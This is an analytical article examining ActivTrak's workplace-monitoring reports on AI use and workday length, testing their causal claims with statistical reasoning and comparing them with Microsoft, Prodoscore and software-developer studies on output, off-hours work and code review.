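ActivTrak's editions show how much the choice of sample or method can matter. The 2024 edition put the average workday in 2023 at 9 hours 5 minutes and the share of employees using AI at 22%. The 2026 edition gives 8 hours 53 minutes and 53% for the same year. The 12-minute difference between the two workday estimates is larger than the whole decline ActivTrak reports from 2023 to 2025.

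## Whether AI caused the rise

ActivTrak's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads" is a causal claim, and most of the coverage repeated it as one. Burleigh wrote that AI tools "add more time to menial tasks". Newport found it unclear why the tools were "having this impact", but assumed the impact was real. Williams (2026) was more careful, writing in *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* that AI adoption "has coincided with denser workdays".

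ActivTrak uses both correlational and causal language. On its help page for the AI dashboards, it offers customers "the correlation" between AI use and productivity. In a later *Productivity Lab Findings* post, Altemus (2026) also used the word "correlation", but under the heading "Deep integration drives shorter workdays".

### What a before-and-after comparison needs

The effect of AI on someone's email time is the difference between the time they spent on email after starting to use AI and the time they would have spent in those months without AI. Nobody can observe the second number, so a before-and-after comparison uses their email time from the previous six months instead. This works only if nothing else that affects email changed around when they started using AI, and if the software recorded both periods equally well.

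Following the same people over time rules out long-standing habits as the cause of the rise. A sales manager who has always sent a lot of email, for example, was already doing so before AI. But the rise could still come from something else that changed at about the same time as the person took up AI.

A large sample doesn't solve this problem, because it reduces the influence of chance but not errors that push most people's results in the same direction. Suppose that in the month adopters first tried ChatGPT, they typically also moved into jobs with 20 more minutes of email a day. Data on 10,584 of them would give a more precise estimate of those 20 minutes than data on ten, but the increase would still come from the change of job, not from ChatGPT.

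In a guide to its Copilot dashboard, Microsoft (2024) warns employers that Copilot is "very likely not solely responsible" for the differences the dashboard shows, and lists seasonality, role shifts and organizational changes as other influences. Seasons could matter in ActivTrak's study because the periods before and after adoption each last only half a year. For example, an accountant who starts using AI on 1 January has a quiet autumn in the first period and tax season in the second. Seasonal effects would mostly cancel out if adoption dates were spread evenly over the year, but ActivTrak doesn't publish the dates.

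### Growth that was already under way

ActivTrak reports no comparison group for email, chat or business-management tools, so readers can't see how much use of these tools would have risen anyway. About 33,000 employees, a fifth of the full sample, didn't use AI in 2025 and could have served as one. ActivTrak did compare AI users with non-users on focus time.

For collaboration time, the trend in the full sample can serve as a rough benchmark. It rose by 34% between 2023 and 2025, which is two years, or four half-years. If it grew at a steady rate *g* per half-year, then

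(1 + *g*)⁴ = 1.34, so *g* ≈ 0.075.

The midpoints of an adopter's "before" and "after" periods are also about half a year apart. An adopter who kept pace with the workforce would have gained about 7.5% in that time. The adopters gained 5%, so there is no sign on this measure that AI contributed to their gain.

The benchmark assumes that collaboration grew steadily, that adopters would have followed the same trend without AI, and that changes in ActivTrak's customer base didn't cause the trend. It also includes AI users, so if AI was driving the trend, comparing adopters with the benchmark understates AI's effect. The understatement is probably small. If the 80% of employees who used AI in 2025 had all gained 5% by adopting it, the overall average would have risen by 4%, far less than 34%. AI could account for more only if its effect kept growing after the first six months.

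However, a general trend can't explain the much larger rises in email and chat. If email time roughly doubled every six months, it would grow about 17-fold in two years, from half an hour a day to more than eight and a half hours. If the adopters' email time really doubled, something specific to them must have happened around the time they took up AI. It could have been the AI or a change in their jobs.

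### When the work grows first

Suppose a project coordinator becomes a manager in March. She now has twelve people to answer instead of two, so her email doubles. That month she also starts asking ChatGPT to draft her weekly updates. In the activity data, her email rises after she adopts AI, but the promotion caused both the extra email and the AI use.

This is more plausible if, as Altemus wrote, high performers "clearly lead the way" in using AI. The comparison sets each person's work against their own earlier work, so someone who has performed well for years doesn't distort it. But high performers tend to get new projects and promotions. If they start using AI then, some of the extra work would have come without AI.

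Promotions probably aren't common enough to double the average adopter's email time, though. If email time tripled for everyone who changed roles and stayed the same for everyone else, just over half of the adopters would have had to change roles around day zero to produce the rise.

Far fewer would be enough if ActivTrak averaged each person's percentage change. If one adopter in twenty went from one minute of email a day to 21 and the other nineteen didn't change at all, the average increase would be 100%. New hires could fit this pattern if they spend their first weeks in training with a nearly empty inbox and then take over a list of clients. Their email would grow with or without AI, and switching from totals to daily averages wouldn't remove the rise.

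The comparison could also understate any increase that AI caused. If a temporary rush prompts someone to try AI, the rush raises their "before" figure, and their activity falls when the rush ends.

### Thin records before day zero

If ActivTrak compared six-month totals, some of the rise may have come from missing earlier data, and not only for new hires. ActivTrak tells new customers that it won't collect data until they install the agent. If a company installed it three months before a long-serving employee took up AI, the software would have recorded about 60 working days before that date and 120 after it. Total email time would then appear to rise 100%, even if the employee spent a steady 30 minutes a day on email.

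The report doesn't show whether this applies to any of the adopters, but the results suggest that missing days weren't the main cause, because they would reduce the "before" total for every category by about the same proportion. If half the days were missing, collaboration time would have roughly doubled along with email, but it rose by only 5%. Missing days could still explain the rise in email if ActivTrak calculated the collaboration figure differently, or if people's true collaboration time fell by nearly half.

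### New computers and software rollouts

Employees may get AI at the same time as other new technology. A company might replace its laptops and move everyone to Microsoft 365 in the same month that it hands out Copilot licences. Someone who used to answer email on their own phone, where the monitoring software couldn't record it, might start answering it on the new laptop. The software would then record more email time even if the person spent no more time on email.

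The 94% rise in time spent in business-management tools fits this explanation well. A company could easily see such a rise if it introduced a new expenses system in the same quarter as its AI tools. Drafting text with ChatGPT seems unlikely to nearly double the time someone spends in human-resources or accounting software.

The employer's settings could also affect day zero. If the March study counted only AI tools classed as productive, as ActivTrak's current dashboards do, some day zeros might be the date a company approved a tool. Applying the categories to past visits would reduce this problem.

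Some evidence weighs against rollouts as a general explanation. ChatGPT accounted for 27 times as many hours as Cursor, the AI coding tool that came second in ActivTrak's ranking. Anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser without waiting for the IT department, so many people probably chose when to start. But Microsoft's tools had the most users, and employees usually get those through their employer. ActivTrak could test the rollout explanation by excluding everyone whose colleagues started using AI in the same week.

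### AI users compared with non-users

The best evidence that AI changed how people work is the fall in focus time, because ActivTrak compared AI users with non-users on this measure. AI users' focus time fell by 9%, or 23 minutes a day according to ActivTrak's press release (2026), which implies a drop from about 4 hours 16 minutes to 3 hours 53 minutes. Non-users' focus time hardly changed.

Economists call this kind of comparison **difference-in-differences**. It subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

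(−23 minutes for AI users) − (about 0 for non-users) = about −23 minutes.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a busy year or an update to ActivTrak's software. If non-users had also lost 15 minutes, only eight minutes of the users' loss could be attributed to AI. The method assumes that both groups' focus time would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used AI, an assumption known as parallel trends. The groups can start with different amounts of focus time.

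There is reason to doubt that assumption here. According to HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak*, a summary of the company's 2025 edition, AI users had 17 more minutes of collaboration a day than non-users and 27 fewer minutes of focus time. AI may have caused some of the collaboration gap. But in the March study, adopters' collaboration time rose by only 5%, or two or three minutes, in the six months after they took up AI, so most of the 17-minute gap probably existed beforehand. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that people in more collaborative jobs were more likely to take up AI.

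Focus time could have been falling faster in those jobs anyway. If everyone's collaboration time grew by 34%, someone who started with an hour a day would gain about 20 minutes, and someone who started with ten minutes would gain about three. If that time came out of their focus time, the first person would lose about 17 minutes more than the second, even if neither used AI. In this example, the difference between their jobs would account for most of the 23 minutes.

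The way the software measures focus may also have contributed. One burst of switching, such as going from a document to ChatGPT and then to email, can count as three minutes of multitasking, so about eight extra bursts a day would be enough to explain the whole fall in measured focus. In that case, AI would have changed the records without necessarily reducing concentration. ActivTrak hasn't settled on an explanation. Its blog suggested that AI may now do some of the hard thinking for which people once needed focus time, or that it may make them switch their attention more often.

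#### Does the fall fit the full sample?

If the 80% who used AI in 2025 had all lost 23 minutes, the full sample's average would have fallen by about 18 minutes, but it fell by only four.

The answer depends partly on who counts as an AI user. ActivTrak's current glossary defines a user as anyone with at least some AI activity in the chosen period, so a longer period produces more users. In August, the company's chief executive, Heidi Farris, put the share much lower, at 43% of 120,620 employees whom the company had followed for three quarters (Farris, 2026, *ActivTrak CEO*). But even if only 43% of the full sample had lost 23 minutes, the average would have fallen by about ten minutes.

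ActivTrak might instead have compared the people who used AI in 2023 (53% of employees) with those who used it in 2025 (80%). If so, AI users must have had about 53 minutes more focus time than non-users in 2023 for the overall average to fall by only four minutes. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 edition, which found that AI users had 27 minutes less.

The figures fit together better if each person loses the 23 minutes once, soon after taking up AI. Many of those who used AI in 2023 would already have lost that time, so that year's average would already include their loss. The later fall would then come mainly from the 27% of employees who started afterwards. Averaged across all employees, their loss would be about six minutes (27% of 23), close to the four that ActivTrak recorded.

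The full sample doesn't rule out a real 23-minute fall in focus time among people who take up AI, but it makes it unlikely that most employees lost that much between 2023 and 2025, unless something else was raising focus time over the same period. ActivTrak doesn't state which years the comparison covers or how it chose a "before" and "after" for people who never adopted AI.

### Criticism of the study

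As of early December 2026, no economist or statistician appears to have published a detailed critique of the March study, and ActivTrak doesn't appear to have publicly answered the objections to its method. The lack of a detailed critique is only weak evidence that the study is sound, because ActivTrak hasn't released the data or the detailed methods that a specialist would need to check the results.

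Some readers objected in the comments under Newport's post. One distrusted a vendor's research. Another, a software developer, wrote that tasks that used to take a week now took an hour, but that they still worked roughly the same hours because their employer expected it. Both the developer and ActivTrak could be right, since a record of time at the computer wouldn't show that the work had become easier.

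### What ActivTrak could publish

ActivTrak probably has most of the data it would need to test these explanations. Four additions would help the most:

- **Week-by-week averages.** These would show the daily minutes in each category for the 26 weeks before and after day zero. If AI caused the increase, email should follow its usual trend until day zero and then climb. If it started climbing a month earlier, a growing workload would be the likelier cause.
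- **A comparison group of later adopters.** ActivTrak could match each adopter with a colleague in the same job who took up AI at least six months later, and compare the two over the same dates. Later adopters are probably more similar to early ones than people who never use AI.
- **Results for people whose circumstances stayed the same.** This analysis would include only employees with complete records and the same job, computer and main software throughout. If email still doubled, new roles, missing days and rollouts couldn't be the reason.
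- **Results by amount of AI use.** If email also doubled for the 9% of AI users who recorded AI time in only one month, AI is unlikely to be the cause. A larger rise among heavier users would point toward AI, though people with growing workloads might also use it more.

An employer could run a stronger test by giving out its first AI licences at random, so that people with growing workloads were no more likely than their colleagues to get one.

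## ActivTrak's later reports on AI users' hours

ActivTrak has compared AI users' hours with other employees' in three analyses besides the March study. The first was in the 2025 edition of its workplace report, and the others were published in July and October 2026. The company drew a different conclusion about the length of the workday each time. It hasn't published a randomised test.

| | 2025 edition | July 2026 | October 2026 |
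|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 218,900 employees, 777 companies | 120,620 employees, 1,009 organizations | 9,140 employees, 467 companies |
| Dates | January 2022 to December 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | April to September 2026 |
| AI users | Anyone using AI tools "in some capacity" (58%) | Anyone in stages 1 to 3 of a maturity scale (43%) | Light, regular and heavy users, by minutes a day |
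| Measures | Workday, focus, collaboration | Productive time, workday span | Workday span, switching, focus sessions |
| Main result | Users' workdays 8 minutes longer than non-users' | Users had 17 more productive minutes than non-users; the deepest users had shorter days than moderate ones | Users' workdays 48 to 90 minutes longer than non-users' |
| Company's message | AI use "doesn't lead to shorter work days" | Deep integration "drives shorter workdays" | AI "contributes to longer workdays" |

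ActivTrak's July press release, *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026), warns readers not to compare its figures with data the company published earlier or at the same time, so the table can't show a trend.

### An eight-minute gap in the 2025 edition

In its 2025 report, ActivTrak found that AI users' workdays were eight minutes longer than non-users'. AI users spent 17 more minutes collaborating, eight more multitasking and 27 fewer on focused work. In total, they had about two minutes less productive time. ActivTrak called the longer days surprising in its press release and suggested that employees might be collaborating more and switching between tools more often.

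The gap had once been over an hour. ActivTrak doesn't date that earlier figure, but it was probably from 2022, when about 28% of employees used AI. If early adopters were mostly people who already worked long days, the gap would shrink as more typical employees started using AI.

That can't fully explain the drop, though. Suppose the original 28% kept their extra hour and the newcomers, another 30% of the workforce, worked days as long as those of the remaining non-users. The gap would still have been 29 minutes. For it to fall to eight minutes, either early adopters' days must have shortened relative to non-users', or newcomers' days must have been about 40 minutes shorter than non-users'. Changes in ActivTrak's customer base could also have contributed. In any of these cases, the extra hour wasn't a fixed consequence of using AI.

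### The maturity stages in July 2026

For the July analysis, ActivTrak followed the same employees for three quarters and sorted them by how deeply they used AI. Its full maturity model has five stages, but the published results cover only the first three, plus a stage 0 for non-users.

| Stage | What the employee is supposed to be doing | What the software looks for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not using AI | No AI use | 57% |
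| 1: research assistance | Asking AI for information without delegating work | Sporadic use, or regular use with a "dwell time" of 10% or less | 27% |
| 2: task execution | Having AI draft text or do routine tasks, then checking the result | Daily use with moderate dwell time, or fewer interactions a day | 14% |
| 3: workflow integration | Using AI across several steps of a job, then approving the result | Frequent daily use with a dwell time above 10% | 2% |

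Dwell time is active time inside an AI application. The software can measure how long and how often someone uses ChatGPT, but not whether they have delegated work to it. An accountant who spends an hour a day asking it quick questions could reach stage 3, while a colleague who spends two minutes instructing an AI agent to prepare a whole report could be in stage 1.

Altemus (2026) wrote in *Moving Beyond the Hype* that many people fear deep AI use will lead to overwork, but that the data suggest "the exact opposite". Her main evidence was that stage 3 users' workdays spanned an average of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for stage 2 users. But both groups used AI, and Altemus doesn't give the span for non-users, so readers can't tell whether either group had a shorter day than people without AI. ActivTrak also didn't measure output, so the stage 3 users may simply have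 done less. The press release makes the more cautious claim that deep integration "may correlate" with efficiency.

If dwell time is a share of the workday, which Altemus doesn't specify, the definition of stage 3 could also favour people with short days. For example, 42 minutes a day in ChatGPT is 10.3% of a day lasting 6 hours 46 minutes but 9.9% of one lasting 7 hours 5 minutes. An employee with the shorter day could qualify for stage 3, while one with the longer day would fall just short.

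ActivTrak could have avoided this problem by checking whether people's days got shorter when they moved up to stage 3. Stage 3 grew from 1,739 users in the first quarter to 2,369 in the second, and about 70% of its users stayed in the stage from one quarter to the next. So roughly 1,150 people, about half of the second-quarter group, were new to it, but ActivTrak published no before-and-after figures for them.

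Altemus also reported that AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day, 17 minutes more than non-users. The gap stayed about the same for three quarters, which she took as proof of lasting efficiency gains. A steady gap is evidence against a brief rise in activity because the tools were new, but we would also expect one if AI users simply had busier jobs. Spending more time in work applications also doesn't make someone more efficient. ActivTrak presented the extra minutes as a benefit in July, although in March it had presented extra minutes in work applications as evidence that AI adds to people's workloads.

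#### The case for moderate use

In August, ActivTrak's chief executive drew a different lesson from the same data. Farris (2026), in *What 120,620 workers reveal about AI maturity*, argued that most organizations should focus on getting employees to stage 2, where the share with healthy utilization peaked at 75%. The share was about five points lower in stage 3, roughly the same as among non-users.

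She also warned about cost. ActivTrak had found that its own employees routinely used the newest, most powerful AI model to rewrite customer emails, which a cheaper model could do. Her other concern was that employees might speed up individual tasks without improving the wider process. Both are sensible reasons not to push everyone toward maximum use, whatever the utilization figures show.

The utilization figures don't add much. In the July analysis, "healthy" meant between four and nine productive hours a day. Stage 3's rate could be lower because more people worked over nine hours, which might be a sign of overwork, or because more worked under four, which might mean AI was saving them time. ActivTrak doesn't say which. In July, Altemus had cited the same 69% rate as a sign that the deepest users were not burning out.

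Farris added that companies should choose their target carefully because "almost no one who goes deep ever comes back". ActivTrak's retention figure doesn't fit that claim. If 30% of stage 3 users leave the stage every quarter, only about 24% stay in it continuously for a year.

### The 90-minute claim

ActivTrak published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) on 29 October. According to Sugue's *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (2026), the company defined light users as people who spent less than 10 minutes a day on AI, regular users as those who spent 10 to 45 minutes, and heavy users as those who spent more than 45 minutes over at least five sessions. Someone who used AI for an hour in a single sitting doesn't seem to fit any of these groups.

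| Measure | AI users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Workday span | 8.4 to 9.1 hours (all AI users) | 7.6 hours (non-users) |
| Share of the day outside scheduled hours | 32.3% (heavy users) | 31.9% (non-users) |
| Application switches per hour | 1.1 (heavy users) | 0.95 (non-users) |
| Uninterrupted focus session | 37.8 minutes (heavy users) | 48.2 minutes (light users) |
| Share of work time in formal meetings | 3% (heavy users) | 5% (non-users) |

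A longer span doesn't necessarily mean more work. Someone who stops work at 16:00 but answers one message at 17:30 has a span 90 minutes longer than if they had left the message until morning. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, nevertheless called these figures the "active workday" and attributed the whole range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours to heavy users, although the range covers AI users in general.

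#### Which users had the longest days?

Heavy users worked 18 minutes more after hours each day than non-users. Patel (2026) pointed out in *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier, Now Study Finds...* that both groups worked almost the same share of their day outside scheduled hours, so most of the difference comes from heavy users' longer days.

These numbers also give a clue to how long heavy users' days were. If the percentages are shares of the workday span:

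- Non-users worked 31.9% of 456 minutes after hours, or about 145 minutes.
- Heavy users worked 18 minutes more, or about 163 minutes.
- If 163 minutes is 32.3% of heavy users' day, the whole day lasted about 506 minutes, or 8.4 hours.

That is the bottom of the range for AI users. The 9.1-hour day and the headline's 90-minute gap would then apply to light or regular users. It would be hard to attribute an extra hour and a half at work to AI when these people use it for less than 45 minutes a day. The calculation doesn't work if the percentages are shares of productive time, which is possible because ActivTrak counts after-hours work in productive minutes.

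In ActivTrak's after-hours figures, even people who didn't use AI apparently did nearly a third of their work outside scheduled hours, perhaps because the schedules in the software don't match the hours people have agreed to work. At weekends, ActivTrak counted only stretches of less than two hours as after-hours work, reasoning that longer ones might be part of a regular schedule. That rule excludes five hours spent catching up on a late project on a Saturday, even though it includes 20 minutes of email.

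#### Short days among non-users

ActivTrak's Gabriela Mauch said AI "contributes to" longer workdays, but a comparison of different people doesn't establish that causal claim. Gil (2026), in *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*, noted that people who already worked long hours might be more likely to start using AI.

The non-users' short days make this more plausible. Non-users averaged 7.6 hours, 68 minutes less than the 8 hours 44 minutes that ActivTrak (2026) gave for the whole workforce in March. The group of AI users with the longest days averaged only 22 minutes more than the whole workforce. If the two studies measured the workday in the same way, most of the 90-minute gap comes from unusually short days among non-users.

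Part-time work could easily produce such an average. If four-fifths of non-users had 8.5-hour days and the rest had four-hour days, the average would be 7.6 hours. Neither Sugue nor Patel mentions any adjustment for jobs or contracted hours. They also don't explain how ActivTrak chose the sample, which averages 20 people per company, compared with about 120 in July.

#### Switching and separate AI windows

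The difference in switching is small, at about two extra switches a day for heavy users. ActivTrak must be defining a switch narrowly, since anyone who checked their email twice an hour would otherwise exceed both averages.

The gap was much larger between people who used AI in different ways. Those whose AI was built into their main work application averaged 0.6 switches an hour, while those who used it in a browser averaged 1.7 to 4.2. ActivTrak called the burden of moving back and forth a possible "swivel-chair tax".

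This may partly reflect different jobs. Software engineers, who were more likely to have embedded AI, also averaged 0.6 switches an hour. Operations managers, who relied more on browser tools, averaged 1.1, rising to 4.1 during periods of heavy coordination. A manager rearranging deliveries will switch between applications a lot, with or without ChatGPT. A fairer test would compare engineers who use embedded AI with those who use it in a browser.

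### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from who counts as an AI user. In the March study, 80% of employees did, but in the July study only 43% did. Different samples and periods could explain some of that gap, but many occasional users may also have counted as AI users in one study and non-users in the other.

Reclassifying them can reverse a result even if nobody's day changes. Take an invented company with 100 employees:

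- 40 use AI regularly and have days of 8 hours 30 minutes.
- 40 use it occasionally and have days of 8 hours.
- 20 never use it and have days of 8 hours 20 minutes.

AI users' average day is five minutes shorter than non-users' if occasional users count as AI users, and 23 minutes longer if they count as non-users.

The workday figures can't all use the same definition either. In July, stage 3 users had a span of 6 hours 46 minutes. In October, the span was 7 hours 36 minutes for people who didn't use AI, and the averages for AI users were longer. The samples differ, but stage 3 and heavy users should be broadly similar people, since 10% of a day that long is about 40 minutes of AI use.

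July's "workday span" figures look more like screen time than the time between the first and last activity. AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time. If stage 2 users were typical, their span of 7 hours 5 minutes would leave only 31 minutes for lunch, breaks, phone calls and everything else. In the March study, total screen time averaged just under seven hours, close to both July spans. If the July spans were screen time, stage 3 users spent 19 fewer minutes at the screen, but they didn't necessarily finish work earlier.

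The July and October results are also less contradictory than ActivTrak's conclusions about them. In July, ActivTrak found that deep AI users had shorter days than moderate users, and in October it found that AI users had longer days than non-users. Both findings could be true. ActivTrak has found longer days among AI users both times it published a direct comparison with non-users, but the gap was eight minutes in one case and up to 90 in the other.

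The larger gap is hard to reconcile with the workforce trend in the March study. AI use rose from 53% to 80% of employees between 2023 and 2025. If AI had lengthened each new user's day by 48 to 90 minutes, the average workday would have grown by 13 to 24 minutes, other things being equal, but it fell by nine minutes. Something else might have shortened workdays over the same period, but it would have had to more than offset an increase of that size.

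ActivTrak's advice to employers has changed less than its findings. In July it argued that adopting AI isn't the same as changing how people work, and in October Mauch said leaders should treat AI use as a way to achieve "measurable gains". ActivTrak sells software for measuring AI's effects, so it has a commercial interest in both messages.

#### Less focus among AI users

Lower focus is the most consistent finding. AI users had 27 minutes less focus time than non-users in the 2025 edition, and their focus time fell by 9% in the March study while non-users' focus time barely changed. In October, heavy users' focus sessions were about 10 minutes shorter than light users'. Altemus and the July press release give no focus figures.

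The three analyses agree, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. But ActivTrak measured a gap between groups in one, a change over time in another and the length of individual sessions in the third. The sessions aren't comparable either, since the average in the March study was 13 minutes, about a third of the October figure for heavy users.

ActivTrak's software can count moving to a separate AI window as a break in focus, which could also partly explain all three results. The low switching rate among people with embedded AI fits this explanation, but the high share of engineers in that group could also produce it. ActivTrak could separate the two explanations by publishing focus time for embedded and browser users in the same job.

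## Activity records from other companies

Microsoft collects activity data through Outlook, Teams and its other office programs, and software companies keep a dated history of who wrote and checked each change to their code. Researchers have used such records to study the years that ActivTrak's reports cover. The best of these studies compare people who adopted AI with people who did not, which ActivTrak's figures on email and chat do not do.

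### Office work

In 2025 Microsoft described an "infinite workday", in which the average worker received 117 emails and 153 Teams messages a day. Over the previous year, Teams messages per person rose by 6%, chats outside nine-to-five hours by 15% and meetings starting after 8 p.m. by 16%. The data run to February 2025 and combine AI users with everyone else, so they can't show whether AI contributed.

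Microsoft's data allow a rough check on ActivTrak's chat figure. The share of employees using AI in ActivTrak's full sample rose by about 13.5 percentage points a year. If each new user's messages had grown by 145%, as adopters' chat time did in ActivTrak's data, that alone would have raised messages per person by nearly 20% a year. Microsoft recorded a 6% rise. The two companies have different customers, and minutes in a chat window aren't the same as messages, but the gap is another reason to doubt that a typical adopter's chat time more than doubled.

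Microsoft also reported that the 20% of users who receive the most meetings, emails and chats are interrupted by one every two minutes. The figure counts every message that arrives, whether or not anyone stops working to read it.

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) also leaves open whether AI adoption intensifies work. Its activity data cover people's use of Copilot and AI agents, and its survey excluded anyone who never uses AI at work. Microsoft sells Copilot, and in 2025 it presented AI as "a way out of the mire". Neither report compares after-hours work among employees with and without Copilot, which would test that claim.

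Prodoscore (2026), which sells software for measuring employees' activity, reported in August that 23.7% of employees at 72 companies had materially more unused capacity than peers in similar roles. Because this compares colleagues with each other, it is better evidence that work is unevenly spread than that people have too little of it, and it could be true even if employees are generally overloaded. If three members of a team work ten hours a day and the fourth works eight, the fourth has more unused capacity than the others, though nobody is short of work.

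Prodoscore analyzed more than 25,000 employees and found that regular AI users were "pulling further ahead" of their peers in performance. In an earlier report, for late 2025, the company defined productivity as the use of cloud tools such as Microsoft 365, customer databases and phone systems. If the later analysis used the same measure, Prodoscore and ActivTrak both found more activity among AI users, which Prodoscore described as better performance and ActivTrak as a heavier workload.

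### Why software gives a clearer test

In software development, some of the output is visible. A developer saves each batch of changes as a "commit" and submits finished work as a "pull request", a proposal to add it to the shared code. A colleague usually reviews the request before someone merges it, and eventually the company releases a new version. Each step leaves a dated record. A merged pull request may be trivial or badly written, but it is a finished piece of work, whereas a minute spent in Outlook may not produce one.

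One person's use of AI can also add to someone else's work. If AI helps a developer go from three pull requests a week to six, a colleague has six to review. If that colleague starts using AI in the same month, a before-and-after comparison like ActivTrak's would link the extra work to the colleague's own AI use rather than the developer's.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, and used Microsoft's data to date some of the adoptions. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as review.

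The researchers didn't measure hours, but one of their checks is relevant to ActivTrak's method. To see how much of the rise came from busy spells, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software to run on different machines. In the first week, commits rose by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker. Most of that increase faded within about five weeks, leaving no lasting effect for GitHub Pro and a 23% increase for Docker.

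A short burst like this probably can't explain a doubling of email time over 180 days. Five weeks are about a fifth of that period, so email time during those weeks would have to be more than six times its normal level to double the 180-day average. A lasting change, such as a promotion, is still a more plausible explanation.

### Developers' hours

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on hours. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

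The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main analysis covered 564 developers, of whom 113 never adopted AI according to the tool logs. The comparison group included some apparent AI users, since 36 of the 113 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

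| Average per developer | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 21 | 43 |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Active days a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days a month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of activity in off-hours | 7% | 11% |

Output roughly doubled, but developers were active on only one more day a month. He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5-fold, though stricter methods give smaller effects. They attribute at most a fifth of the gain to extra working days. Output roughly tripled among heavy users and didn't rise among light users, but this difference may be partly because productive developers found more uses for AI.

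The recorded day, from a developer's first commit, pull request or review to the last, grew by about 40 minutes after adoption. Some of that increase may be an artefact of the measure. Someone who works from nine to five but submits work only at 11:00 and 15:00 has a recorded day of four hours. If AI helps them submit something at 9:30 and 16:30 as well, the recorded day becomes seven hours, even though they still work from nine to five.

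The off-hours share is harder to explain this way, because extra entries spread evenly over the day would leave it unchanged. It rose by about two percentage points among adopters compared with colleagues in the same month. The pattern was similar when the researchers excluded commits, which AI agents can make unattended. Commits also nearly doubled, from 79 to 150 a month, so the number made in off-hours may have roughly tripled. This suggests that more work spread into the evening, although the hours worked then didn't necessarily triple.

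Records from Multitudes, which sells tools for tracking software teams, also show more work outside normal hours. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, the more than 500 developers Multitudes studied merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more out-of-hours commits. Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, linked the longer hours to pressure from employers, but the study didn't prove that AI caused them. If all commits grew as fast as pull requests, the out-of-hours share of commits fell slightly.

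Pressure can also affect who uses AI. LeadDev's *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success* (2026) reports that Multitudes found junior and mid-level developers used AI more during a high-pressure period, while senior engineers largely paused their adoption. A busy period may therefore be a cause of AI use as well as a result of it.

Evening work may grow even when employers don't demand AI use. A talk summary from Web Directions describes a six-month study of 88 engineers in which out-of-hours commits rose, although managers favoured "trust over mandates". *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found only a small difference in public code, where 37.2% of commits containing AI code came outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other commits. There was no consistent difference at weekends. The paper compared commits, so it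 doesn't show whether anyone began working later.

Two other studies focus on what developers produce. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves over 43 weeks. In weeks when they used Copilot more, the engineers completed more pull requests for the same amount of coding time. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Because the study holds coding time constant, it can't show whether AI lengthens the workday, but it does suggest that longer hours aren't the only source of extra output.

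JetBrains, a maker of coding tools, supplied two years of editor records from 800 developers for *Evolving with AI* (2026). AI users typed 587 more characters with each passing month, compared with 75 more for non-users. More typing could mean more intense work, but it doesn't show that people worked longer hours. In the accompanying survey, 56.5% said AI had reduced their coding time and 14.5% said AI had increased it.

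### More code for colleagues to check

At the company that wanted to double its output, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. That left about twice as many requests per reviewer. The company coped partly by using AI to check code, and the share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Taking that into account, the number of human-reviewed requests per reviewer rose by about 60%:

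3.1 × (68 ÷ 89) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.6.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The workload clearly grew, but time spent reviewing may have grown much less.

In open-source projects, the extra work may fall on experienced developers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared projects in languages that Copilot supported well to projects in other languages. After Copilot's launch, the projects in well-supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code but also had to rework more pull requests.

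Some employees notice this burden. In a company case study, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents said they handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. They may have been wrong about which material was AI-generated, and some of it would have needed checking anyway.

Faros, which sells analytics to engineering departments, reports much greater strain. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. From the low-use to the high-use quarters, the number of pull requests a developer touched each day rose by 67%, and tasks returning to "in progress" from another stage rose by 14%. Median time in review rose by 441%, according to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*.

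Faros had no comparison group, and AI use was generally rising, so other changes over the two years could have contributed. It also published only results with a statistically significant link to AI use, leaving out the measures that stayed the same. Time in review includes waiting for a reviewer, so a request that takes ten minutes to read may be recorded as three days in review.

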